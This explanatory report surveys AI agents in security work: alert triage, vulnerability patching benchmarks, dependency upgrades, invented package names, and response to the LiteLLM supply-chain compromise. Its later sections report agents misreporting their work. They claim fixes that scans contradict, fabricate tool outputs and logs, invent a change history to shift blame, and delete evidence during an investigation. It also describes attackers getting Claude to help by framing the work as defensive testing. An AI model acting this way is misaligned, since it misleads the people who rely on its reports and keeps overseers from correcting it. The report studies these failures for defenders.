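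About one in ten of GPT-5.5's "not affected" verdicts was wrong, compared with one in 200 of the dismissals by QRS with the Claude models. Most of that difference comes from the base rate of real problems, which was 29% in VEX-Bench and 5% among the QRS candidates. When real problems are rare, nearly every dismissal is right even if the agent misses a substantial share of those problems. A low error rate among dismissals is therefore little evidence that an agent catches real problems, unless the company also knows how many there were to find.

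Developers also have to decide what happens when the agent fails. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a system that keeps every alert in a batch if the model times out or returns an unreadable answer. GitHub's system rejects a report with missing or inconsistent information, since this often means that the model has made something up. This reduces reviewers' work, but it can discard a real vulnerability because one step failed. GitHub's system can also apply people's past reasons for dismissing alerts to new ones, which saves work but could repeat a mistake if those reasons were unsound.

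Some products already close cases without human review. Red Hat, which helped build VEX-Bench, sells an analysis tool whose agent checks whether an application can reach a vulnerable function. If it finds that the application can't, it automatically declares the flaw not exploitable. Customers would need to have someone recheck a sample of the closed cases to learn how often that is wrong.

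## Writing patches and upgrading dependencies

Agents also write patches for confirmed flaws and upgrade products to the repaired versions of their components.

A security patch is correct if it closes every known path to the flaw and leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged. Suppose the date library hangs on very long strings, and an agent patches the parser to reject anything over 20 characters. The web shop no longer hangs when a visitor types a long string. But if another function reads dates from uploaded files and calls the same slow code directly, an attacker can still hang the shop with a file. The shop now also rejects "Wednesday, 30 September 2026", which has 28 characters.

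Developers usually check a patch by rerunning the reproducer and then the project's tests. The reproducer is a single input, so if it no longer triggers the flaw, that shows only that the patch has blocked one path. The tests cover only the cases developers thought of, and most predate the flaw's discovery. In this example, the patch would pass both checks unless a test happened to use a long date.

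A patch can also introduce a new flaw, as one of OSS Scanner's suggestions to curl would have done. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* found that Llama 3.3's fixes for more than 20,000 reported issues introduced 185 new vulnerabilities, compared with 20 from the developers' own fixes. Llama 3.3's rate was still below one new vulnerability per hundred fixes, and the model is now old.

### Stopping the crash without fixing the flaw

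*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in mruby, a lightweight version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler should pack a function call's arguments into an array once there are 15, but because of a wrong constant it sometimes didn't. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as an array and read the wrong memory. The developers corrected the constant in the compiler. An agent instead added a check where the program crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could still read the wrong memory. If the first argument happened to be a real array, the program kept running with the wrong arguments and gave no error.

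To find out how common this is, the researchers tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ projects, each with a cause outside the functions listed in the crash report. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' published ones, so the researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of cases. In 81.7%, its patch worked against other inputs that trigger the same flaw. Only 59.2% of cases also passed the project's tests and gave the same output on harmless inputs as a patch the researchers had checked by hand. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw raised that last figure only to 61.5%.

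Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the crash but failed the other checks, and half of these only added a local check near the crash. Other agents' patches removed too much code. One avoided an overflow in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

The reproducer is also a poor way to choose between agents. OpenHands, an open-source agent, stopped 96.2% of the crashes with GPT-5 and 77.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, yet it solved slightly more of the tasks with Gemini.

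These flaws were harder than average by design, so the 59.2% probably understates how well agents do on ordinary ones. Strict checks can also reject good patches. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (giovannigatti, 2026) found that five of the tests in a similar comparison had rejected valid fixes. Correcting those tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points.

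### 1Password's FLAWED study

The password-manager company 1Password published a larger experiment, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, in August 2026 and updated it in October. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The paper counts a patch as successful only if it closes all known ways to exploit the flaw and makes no erroneous change to the program's behaviour.

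The study used six serious flaws, one each in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging server ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and the coding tool Gemini CLI. All six became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the patches in three ways: in a single attempt, with the chance to revise after a validator had checked the patch, or while exploring the code freely. Each flaw had nine prompts, which differed in style, in instructions, and in how complete and correct their information was. The models wrote 20 patches for each combination, for a total of 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

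Both models then graded every patch, and the published rates are averages of the two grades. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and left other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
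| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The success rate was 31% when the prompt contained only correct information about the flaw and its fix, and 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix. An agent working from a mistaken report is therefore about half as likely to patch the flaw successfully.

Many of the failed patches covered only some of the vulnerable code paths. Some changed other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input or by replacing an allowlist with a denylist.

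More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, both models often neutralised certain characters before they reached an unsafe component that evaluates expressions. A sound fix replaces that component with a restricted one. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes Hoodlet as saying that only about 17% were left after removing fragile patches. This fits the other figures better as a share of all patches, since reducing 26% by a third gives about 17%, although the quotation presents it as a share of the successful ones.

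The thousands of patches were all attempts at the same six flaws, and success varied widely between flaws. The 26% figure therefore can't predict how a model would do on a different flaw. It is even less useful for simple flaws, because the researchers chose ones with complicated fixes. Models also did most of the grading, although people reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed.

The paper and 1Password's article report the researchers' prediction differently. In the paper, they predicted that the models would either fail to fix the flaw or add a new one more than 30% of the time, while in the article they predicted a success rate above 67%. The results confirm the first prediction and refute the second, but in both versions the researchers expected the models to do better than they did.

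1Password acknowledges criticism that its default settings and cost limits may have limited the models' performance. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study omitted newer models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. (It also gives a success rate of 47%, which seems to include patches that changed other behaviour.) But a newer model might not help much. On PatchBench, Opus 4.8 with Claude Code solved 56.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex solved only 2.4 percentage points more. The much lower rate in FLAWED therefore probably comes more from its choice of flaws, misleading prompts and grading than from the models.

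### Patches that judges and maintainers accepted

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven automatic systems searched open-source projects for planted flaws and tried to patch them. The rules prohibited human help, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company whose system came second. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA. CyberScoop reported that they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C.

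A scoring algorithm judged those patches, but automatic checks miss some bad ones. Shen and colleagues report that *SoK* (2026), a later study of the contest, found that 16% to 38% of the patches from the winning system and from Claude Code were wrong even though they could pass every automatic check.

The winners, Team Atlanta, repeated the exercise with agents from early 2026 in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). They had ten combinations of agent and model try to patch 63 crashes from the final, with up to three attempts each, and then reviewed the patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 (71%), compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model. But of the patches that passed all the automatic checks, about 20% from the best combinations and about 40% from the weakest were still wrong.

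Team Atlanta found 145 such patches. The most common fault, in 55 of them, was that the patch changed or broke something else, for example by adding an early exit that skipped later processing. Another 38 suppressed the symptom without fixing the cause. In a variant of the Log4j flaw, many agents limited a lookup feature to certain protocols when the right fix was to turn the feature off. The team got better results by having another agent choose among patches from several agents. This generally did at least as well as the best single agent, and three patches were enough.

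Google has published a count of accepted patches for its agent CodeMender, but no success rate. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of the agent's security fixes in six months, and Poireault gave the same number when CodeMender became a commercial service in 2026. The agent uses a debugger and program-analysis tools, and a separate model compares the old and new code for unintended changes. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the projects.

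In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that finds crashes in open-source projects by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's tests. During the beta, a Google engineer also reviews it. Neither post gives the number of patches that reviewers or maintainers rejected.

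OpenAI's programme, Patch the Planet, also relies on people. Engineers from Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to find flaws, triage the results and work on patches with the maintainers. They proposed 64 changes in the first week, and maintainers had merged 37 of them, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of the changes added tests, scanning tools or features rather than security fixes.

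Trail of Bits gives the programme's latest totals as 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases and 679 patches, of which maintainers have merged 472, or 70%. This is not a reliable acceptance rate, because the other 207 patches are all still open and the totals have no category for patches that maintainers refused. One maintainer commented that the patches worked and needed only minor tweaks. Mierczuk and colleagues, however, use two of the programme's patches as a case study of limitations that their own tool would have helped to reveal.

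These results are compatible with FLAWED. Google and OpenAI count the patches that remain after experts have discarded or repaired the bad ones, whereas FLAWED counts nearly every attempt. A company with engineers who know the code can probably get results similar to Google's and OpenAI's. A company that merges whatever passes its tests should expect a substantial share of its patches to be wrong, perhaps the 20% to 40% that Team Atlanta found, or more if the flaws are complicated.

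### Upgrading to a repaired version

A company that upgrades a dependency needs a version that exists, is free of the flaw and works with the rest of the product. Suppose the date library's maintainers fix the hang in versions 2.1.4 and 3.0. Version 2.1.3 exists but is still vulnerable. Version 3.0 is safe, but it renames several functions, so the web shop's code has to change.

Scanners can often identify a safe version of a vulnerable dependency, yet many upgrades are never made. Snyk, which sells a scanner and an upgrade agent, found a known fixed version for 94% of the vulnerabilities in its customers' dependencies, but customers had resolved only about 10%. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 307 upgrades in 43 open-source projects. An upgrade passed only if the dependencies installed successfully in a fresh container, a new scan did not find the targeted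 flaws, the project built, and every test that had passed before still passed.

All three agents in the comparison used Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Method | Targeted flaws gone | Tests still pass | All four checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the version number and change nothing else | 62.2% | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Code alone | 63.5% | 98.7% | 59.6% |
| Claude Code with Snyk's scan and recommended version | 83.7% | 99.0% | 77.5% |
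| Snyk's own agent | 97.1% | 95.4% | 90.2% |

Claude Code on its own did better on the tests than Snyk's agent partly because it often left the flaw in place, which rarely breaks anything. In 70 of its 124 failures, it claimed to have fixed vulnerabilities that the scan still found. A company that checked only the agent's report and the test results would have believed those products were safe.

Snyk built the benchmark, sells the agent that won, and used its own database to supply the tasks and judge the results. Claude Code on its own had no access to that database, so it may have lost some points for choosing versions that another database lists as fixed. The comparison with the second Claude Code setup is fairer because that setup had the recommended version number, and it still finished 12.7 percentage points behind. But Snyk's agent introduced known vulnerabilities in 62 attempts, about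 twice as many as either Claude Code setup, and the benchmark does not penalise this. Testing was also weak for six projects, which accounted for 91 of the upgrades and had at most four passing tests to begin with.

Upgrading to a new major version is harder because major versions often change how other programs must call the library. Snyk's agent passed 81% of these upgrades and Claude Code alone passed 42%. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 203 real upgrades, all of which had required developers to change their code or tests. The agents could not see the tests. The best agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 49.3% of the upgrades, and 65 were not completed by any agent.

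The most common problem was an incomplete change. In one case, a new version of a library for GitLab, a code-hosting service, used a larger number type for its identifiers. Two agents updated the code that calls the library, but a helper function still converted the identifiers back to the old type. Luo and colleagues then wrote instructions telling agents to consult the migration guide, update all the affected code and test the result. With these instructions, the best agent completed 15% more cases. Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades*, had also built agents around migration guides, but tested them only on three artificial projects.

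### Packages and versions that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The main study of this, *We have a package for you!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025), tested 16 models on about 40,000 programming questions, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). Of 2.23 million package references, 440,445 (19.7%) were to invented packages, with 205,474 different names. The same names tend to recur when someone repeats a prompt, as Endor Labs notes, which makes them useful to attackers.

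An attacker can register a package name that a model has invented and wait for developers to install the package on a model's advice. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Loupia reported that the large npm attack of August 2026 exploited invented names.

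*State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025), a report for the security company Endor Labs, found that 34% of the dependencies recommended by AI coding tools were invented and 49% had known vulnerabilities. About one in five recommended versions was safe, which Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* defines as neither invented nor vulnerable. The 34% is not directly comparable with the 19.7% from the USENIX study, which used different models and prompts.

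Both studies tested models that are now old. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reran the USENIX prompts on frontier models from 2026 and found that the range had shrunk but the threat remained.

A model can also invent a version of a real package. Digital Today reported that Sonatype, another security company, examined 36,870 upgrade recommendations from the summer of 2025 for packages in four registries. Nearly 28% of GPT-5's recommendations involved a version or upgrade path that did not exist. Techzine attributes the problem to models recommending upgrades without checking real sources.

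A script can catch recommendations for nonexistent packages or versions without using a language model. Before accepting a recommendation, the script looks up the package in the registry, which lists its packages and their published versions, and rejects the recommendation if the name or version is missing. The package installer does much the same, so an invented version usually causes a failed build and some wasted time rather than a break-in.

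The lookup does not catch an invented name that somebody has already registered. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer. Half of the invented names that their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor imitations of well-known projects. The detector caught these with a classifier that uses the package's name and registry details.

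The lookup also does not show whether a version is safe to use. The compromised version 8.14.0 of jscrambler was listed in the npm registry. A version with a known vulnerability also passes the lookup, so the script has to check a vulnerability database too. Only a build and tests can show whether the product still works with that version.

Agents that can install packages may rarely need the lookup, because they find out that they invented a version when the installation fails. In VulnBump, Claude Code could reach the registries, and its upgrades installed correctly about 95% of the time even without Snyk's help. Its main mistake, in 64 of 307 attempts, was choosing a version that existed but that Snyk still listed as vulnerable.

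## Incident response and audit evidence

On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded to PyPI two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use language models from many providers. PyPI quarantined them two hours and 32 minutes later, blocking further downloads, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). By then, developers and automated builds had downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

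FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the malware collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's own. Every company that used LiteLLM had to find out whether it was affected. This work, called scoping, means answering five questions.

| Question | What an agent can do with the records | What would confirm the answer |
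|---|---|---|
| Which machines installed it? | Search build logs and package caches for the two version numbers | The package's files on the machine, or an installer log with the exact version |
| When? | Compare installation times with the hours when PyPI offered the versions | The installer's timestamps and PyPI's upload and quarantine times |
| What ran? | Read the malicious code without running it, then look for its traces | Process records, files the malware created, traffic to the attacker's server |
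| Which credentials were exposed? | List everything on the machine that the malware could read | Login records can show that a thief used a credential, but hardly anything can show that nobody copied it |
| What should the company revoke? | Match the exposed credentials to accounts and services | The provider's record that the old credential no longer works |

### Finding every installation

The compromised version can arrive by a route nobody thinks to check. The main project at FutureSearch, an AI research company, used an old, safe version of LiteLLM, so a search of its dependency list would have found nothing wrong. But FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reports that a plug-in for the code editor Cursor downloaded version 1.82.8, which was compromised, onto an engineer's laptop as one of its own dependencies. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) repeats a count of 2,337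 packages that depended on LiteLLM, about 88% of which did not restrict the version in a way that excluded the malicious ones.

The published times also disagree. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an exposure window of about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. That must be too short, because FutureSearch downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI's figures put the quarantine at about 13:11. Willison reported 46,996 downloads, well under half of PyPI's total, based on an assumed window of 46 minutes. An agent that relied on the shorter window would wrongly clear machines that had installed the malware later.

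LiteLLM told users to check installations up to 16:00, which is a safe margin. But its page also includes a user-contributed script that searches a company's GitHub build logs only up to 12:44. If downloads came at an even rate, about 21,000 of the 119,000 would fall in the 27 minutes the script leaves out.

The script also treats a build with a missing log as having no match, and its search pattern matches "litellm-1.82.8" but not "litellm==1.82.8", the form used by the installer uv. In either case the script can end with "No matches found", and an agent that reported this as "no machines affected" would be claiming more than the search supports. A useful report would separately list the machines with a match, those with complete records and no match, and those without usable records.

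Responders also need to know the exact version. LiteLLM 1.82.7 had malicious code in a file of its server program, while 1.82.8 also had a file that Python runs every time it starts. A record that 1.82.8 was installed is therefore stronger evidence that the malware ran than the same record for 1.82.7. In November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that on GitHub the later version targeted the temporary identity tokens that some build pipelines can request. A responder who knows only that one of the two versions ran can't tell whether those tokens were at risk.

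### An agent on an infected laptop

FutureSearch published the transcript of its engineer's conversation with the coding agent Claude Code, and this seems to be the only detailed public account of someone using an LLM agent to respond to a package compromise.

The engineer's laptop had frozen with about 11,000 processes running. The engineer forced a restart at 11:09 and four minutes later asked the agent what had happened. The agent found a report from an earlier shutdown, at 01:36, and based its explanation on it. It concluded that the suspicious commands were not malware and that Claude Code had probably got stuck in a loop. When the engineer supplied a fragment of one command from a photo of the screen, the agent fitted it to the same theory.

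When the engineer objected that the 01:36 shutdown was a separate event, the agent blamed an update to the editor. Its new timeline included the LiteLLM download at 10:58, but the agent attached no importance to the download. At about 11:40, a search of the installed tools for the text of the suspicious command found the malicious file.

The agent was much more useful from then on. It decoded the malware, listed the credentials it could have taken, traced the infection from the editor through the plug-in to LiteLLM, and noticed that GitHub had no release matching the version on PyPI. At the engineer's request, it downloaded the package into an isolated container and confirmed that the file was there. The engineer emailed PyPI at 11:58, exactly when PyPI received its first report according to its own figures, so the agent may well have shortened the attack for everybody else.

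But if the engineer had accepted the agent's first answer, the investigation would have ended with a false negative. FutureSearch commented that it took "some healthy skepticism" to get the agent to look for malice.

The agent also destroyed evidence. When the engineer asked it to confirm that it had found the file, it replied that it had found two cached copies and deleted both. Part of the file survived in the agent's saved output. PyPI was also still offering the package, so the engineer could download it again, but that would have been impossible an hour and a half later. LiteLLM advised users to remove the file but to preserve relevant material if a security team was investigating. Deleting the copies did not solve the problem either, because the engineer later opened Cursor and triggered the malicious package again.

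The agent then declared that the company's Kubernetes cluster, the group of machines that runs its services, had not been compromised. It had looked for the programs that this malware installs on such clusters and found none, which is good evidence that the malware had not spread that way. But an attacker could have used the login details stolen from the laptop to copy data without installing anything. Ruling that out would have required the cluster's access logs. The agent recommended replacing the login details as a precaution.

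### Benchmarks for security investigation

ExCyTIn-Bench, from 2025, is one of several benchmarks that test agents on investigations. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), it gives an agent 57 tables of security logs, which the agent searches with database queries. The questions come from a graph that connects alerts with the things they mention, such as accounts and machines. The agent gets partial credit for reaching intermediate steps. *DiagChain* (2026) notes that even strong models left a lot of room for improvement, and that results varied with the number of steps between the starting point and the answer and with the amount of data to search.

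*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) uses 794 test cases, created by replaying real incident patterns in cloud accounts, that are meant to distinguish agents that investigate from agents that rephrase the alert. Another language model graded the results and gave credit only for concrete forensic evidence. Amazon's own agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. It also found an average of 5.67 important facts per case that were not in the alert.

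If only 50 of 1,000 alerts were real, those rates would give a precision of about 16%, because the agent would also confirm about 253 false alarms. Amazon built both the benchmark and the agent, so results from other agents on the same cases would also be useful.

Three other designs from 2026 test different parts of the work:

- *SecRespond* (2026) gives the agent a copy of the disk from a compromised cloud server, plus alerts and scan results. The agent writes an incident report, and a language model grades it against a list of checkpoints.
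- *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests 11 models on 25 incidents with 229 questions, and on sorting 135 alert scenarios into real and false.
- DiagChain asks agents to reconstruct an attack step by step and to support the reconstruction with evidence.

SecRespond comes closest to the FutureSearch case, because the agent has to explain what happened on one machine from the files left on it. But none of these benchmarks seems to be built around a compromised package. A supply-chain investigation often starts with a public warning rather than an alert from the company's own systems. The responder has to search every laptop, build server and container image, and most of them won't have the package installed. Some logs no longer exist, and the official exposure times may be wrong, as they were in March. An agent could do well at analyzing the disk of a machine known to be infected and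 still miss one infected laptop among a thousand others.

Early mistakes can also compound during long investigations. *LLM agents security duality* warns that small deviations can compound when an agent bases each step on the last. In the FutureSearch transcript, the agent interpreted new evidence to fit its first theory until a search found something the theory could not explain.

### What counts as evidence

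A company may later have to show an auditor, a customer or a regulator what it found and did. AS 1105, the US standard on evidence for financial audits, requires evidence to be relevant and reliable. Relevant evidence bears on the claim the auditor is testing. Reliability depends on the source and on how the auditor obtained the evidence, so evidence from an independent source is generally more reliable than the company's own statement, and an original is generally more reliable than a copy. A security auditor can apply the same tests.

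NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its incident-response guidance that responders keep such evidence usable by recording their actions during an investigation and preserving the integrity and provenance of the data they collect. That means nobody should be able to alter the data unnoticed, and the company should be able to show where it came from.

If an agent reports that "the release server installed LiteLLM 1.82.6 and is not affected", an auditor can't verify the claim without checking the underlying records. The agent may have read the wrong server's log, missed a second installation or made up a log line, and a second run might produce a different answer. The installer's log is better evidence because the program that performed the installation wrote it at the time. If the report gives the log's location, the line number and a checksum (a short code calculated from the file's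 contents that changes if the file is edited), the auditor can check the claim against the original log.

The agent's summary can still guide investigators through many records, and the transcript of its commands can be evidence of how the investigation was done. FutureSearch's transcript shows that the agent deleted the cached files, which an investigator would need to know. Few agents leave a record this usable, and Nie and colleagues conclude that the field has not yet built agents whose behaviour is auditable.

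Genuine logs can also be misleading. On October 21, 2026, an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM, this time through the project's own release pipeline. Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen two engineers' access tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

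An agent that gathered audit evidence for that release would have found two approvals in the log and marked the requirement as met. The log is authentic, but it shows only which accounts approved the release. Checking the signature would not have helped either, because the pipeline had signed the malicious version. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* (2026) reports that the malicious releases in a May attack on more than 170 packages also had valid signatures.

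Early accounts of an incident can be wrong whether a person or an agent writes them. Jensen and Wang say that some of LiteLLM's status updates during the October investigation proved inaccurate or incomplete. LiteLLM (2026) left the original text online as a record and added a link to the corrected account. The same practice would suit an agent's summaries, since deleting an incorrect early summary would hide why the responders acted as they did.

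Agents can plausibly save auditors a lot of searching, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often they attach the wrong document to an audit requirement or miss a document that exists.

### Revoking credentials

After finding the malware, Claude Code gave the FutureSearch engineer a list of credentials to replace immediately. That was good advice in March, but the malware in the May attack deleted the user's files if somebody revoked the stolen token. The keyv attack in August used a similar trap. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, writes that revoking credentials at once had been right in almost every earlier supply-chain incident he had worked on. An agent that has learned from those incidents is likely to recommend the same thing, so someone has to find out what the malware does before following that advice.

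Someone also has to confirm that the revocation happened. The attack on LiteLLM began with a master key that the company had accidentally published on May 27. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. The attacker used it on October 10. An agent that read the list of keys to revoke could easily have reported the incident as resolved. A failed login attempt with the old key would have been proper evidence that the key had been revoked.

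Revoking everything avoids such oversights but takes a lot of work. During the October incident, LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services.

### Legal deadlines

The reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began as scheduled on September 11, 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). They apply to manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU, including software. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) that organisations which support open-source projects must also report to the extent that they are involved in developing the products.

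Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident. The reports go through a single online platform to the national incident-response team and ENISA, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

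Brombach (2026) points out in *CRA Reporting* that the Act defines a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission. An agent's unsupported claim probably does not meet that standard. Logs already attached to the claim are valuable because 24 hours is very little time to check evidence once a company has it. Brombach adds that an incident confined to a company's development systems counts only if it leads, or could lead, to a compromise of the products. Malware on a laptop with no access to releases may therefore not need to be reported, while the same malware on a release server probably does.

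### How one wrong finding spreads

Suppose an attack like the one in March hits a company that sells payroll software in the EU. In one scenario, an agent finds "litellm-1.82.8" in the release server's log and reports that the server installed the malware, but the line comes from a download that failed because PyPI had already quarantined the package. In another, the agent finds only a safe version in the product's dependency list and reports that the company is not affected, but a plug-in has installed the malware on a developer's laptop, which holds a key for publishing releases.

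| Step | False positive: the release server | False negative: the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The team takes a clean server offline, and releases stop | The laptop stays in use |
| Credentials | The team replaces every key on the server, and a service that used an old key breaks | The stolen release key keeps working |
| Legal report | The company sends an early warning within 24 hours | The company sends nothing, because it is not aware of an incident |
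| Customers | They receive a warning and spend time checking their own systems | They receive no warning and may install a malicious update |
| Audit file | A quoted log line that does not show an installation | A genuine dependency list that does not cover laptops |

An engineer who opens the server's full log will see that the download failed. The company can then correct its account in the 72-hour notification, although its customers will already have lost time. If the team had wiped the server before anyone read the log, the company might never be able to show that the server was clean, and it would have to keep treating the keys as stolen.

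The mistake about the laptop may stay hidden until someone uses the key, which can happen quickly. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that people downloaded the malicious LiteLLM version about 49,000 times in October, and that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of its upload. Google (2026) describes a group that steals credentials through compromised packages and then sells them or works with extortion gangs.

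It can also take months, as it did with LiteLLM's master key, so a few weeks without incident are little evidence that the agent was right. By the time the company learns of the theft, the build service may have deleted the logs that could show which other machines installed the package. The 24-hour deadline starts only then, and the company has to write its early warning with fewer records than it had on the day of the attack.

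## How agent output goes wrong across tasks

Some failures can occur in any of these tasks. For example, an agent can make up a test result in a bug report, a patch or an incident timeline, and it is equally hard for a reader to notice in all three.

### Evidence that does not exist

A language model writes text that is likely to follow from its context, which includes a tool's output just after an agent runs the tool. In a long session, older output can drop out of the context, and the model may fill the gap with something plausible. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a penetration-testing agent whose final section did not match the evidence it had recorded three phases earlier. The agent also confidently described files it had never opened.

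Agents sometimes report results from tools that never ran. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests in which a model reported hidden text supposedly found by the program zsteg, which was not installed. The same model said that a command had produced the correct checksum, but the correct value was different.

The best-known case is an attack in September 2025, when a group that Anthropic describes as Chinese and state-sponsored misused Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. They had told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, so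 there is little reason to think it would have been more accurate for a real defender. Anthropic did not say what share of the claims were false.

An invented result looks the same as a real one because it also names a tool, a file and a value. Another model in the evaluations with zsteg often put its false conclusions under headings such as goal, method, tool and result, which made them look more credible.

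*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies incidents with coding assistants, including 86 unsupported claims to have done or investigated something and 53 cases of fabricated evidence such as fake logs. In one fabrication case, an agent that had caused a crash made up a history of code changes that pointed away from its own changes. These counts show that the problem is real but not how common it is, because people mostly report incidents when something has gone wrong.

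### Real work, overstated results

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers during ordinary software work with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went further than the record supported. Some of the claims that went further may still have been true.

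To see what kinds of false claims agents make, they analysed 339 claims from other conversations in which the agent had backed down after a user challenged it. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a claim can be of more than one kind.

| Kind of claim | Share | What one agent reported | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The task was "Done" | The agent had sent the change to the wrong place |
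| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A check was "All clean" | The agent had kept only a summary line of the output, and a later check found an error |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | One audio component was causing the silence | Nothing had isolated that component as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The new version was running and healthy | The healthy result belonged to the previous version |

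In many of these cases the agent had done real work. The agent in the first row ran 225 tests, all of which passed, before reporting that it was done. A developer who spot-checked the report would have found real tests and a real change, and might well have accepted the conclusion. Claude Code also reported vulnerabilities as fixed in the VulnBump test when a scan still found them.

The table covers only errors that users noticed. Users probably find it harder to notice that a healthy result belongs to the wrong version than that a feature still doesn't work, so the true rate of misattributed evidence may be higher than 8.3%.

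The overall rate of 37% comes from general programming and may not hold for security work. The rate also depends on the system and on what counts as false. Nie and colleagues mention a system that writes up security alerts and cites the evidence. Its developers reported a hallucination rate of 0.1% on 1,000 alerts.

### Which false claims have become rare

Completely invented work seems to have become rare in the newest agents. Invented reports to curl had practically stopped by the spring of 2026. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) evaluated four coding agents. The two whose logs showed when they ran tests, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran them before their final message in all 288 steps.

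*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a more direct test. Fourteen combinations of model and software received small programming jobs, each with a shortcut that only looked like a solution. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

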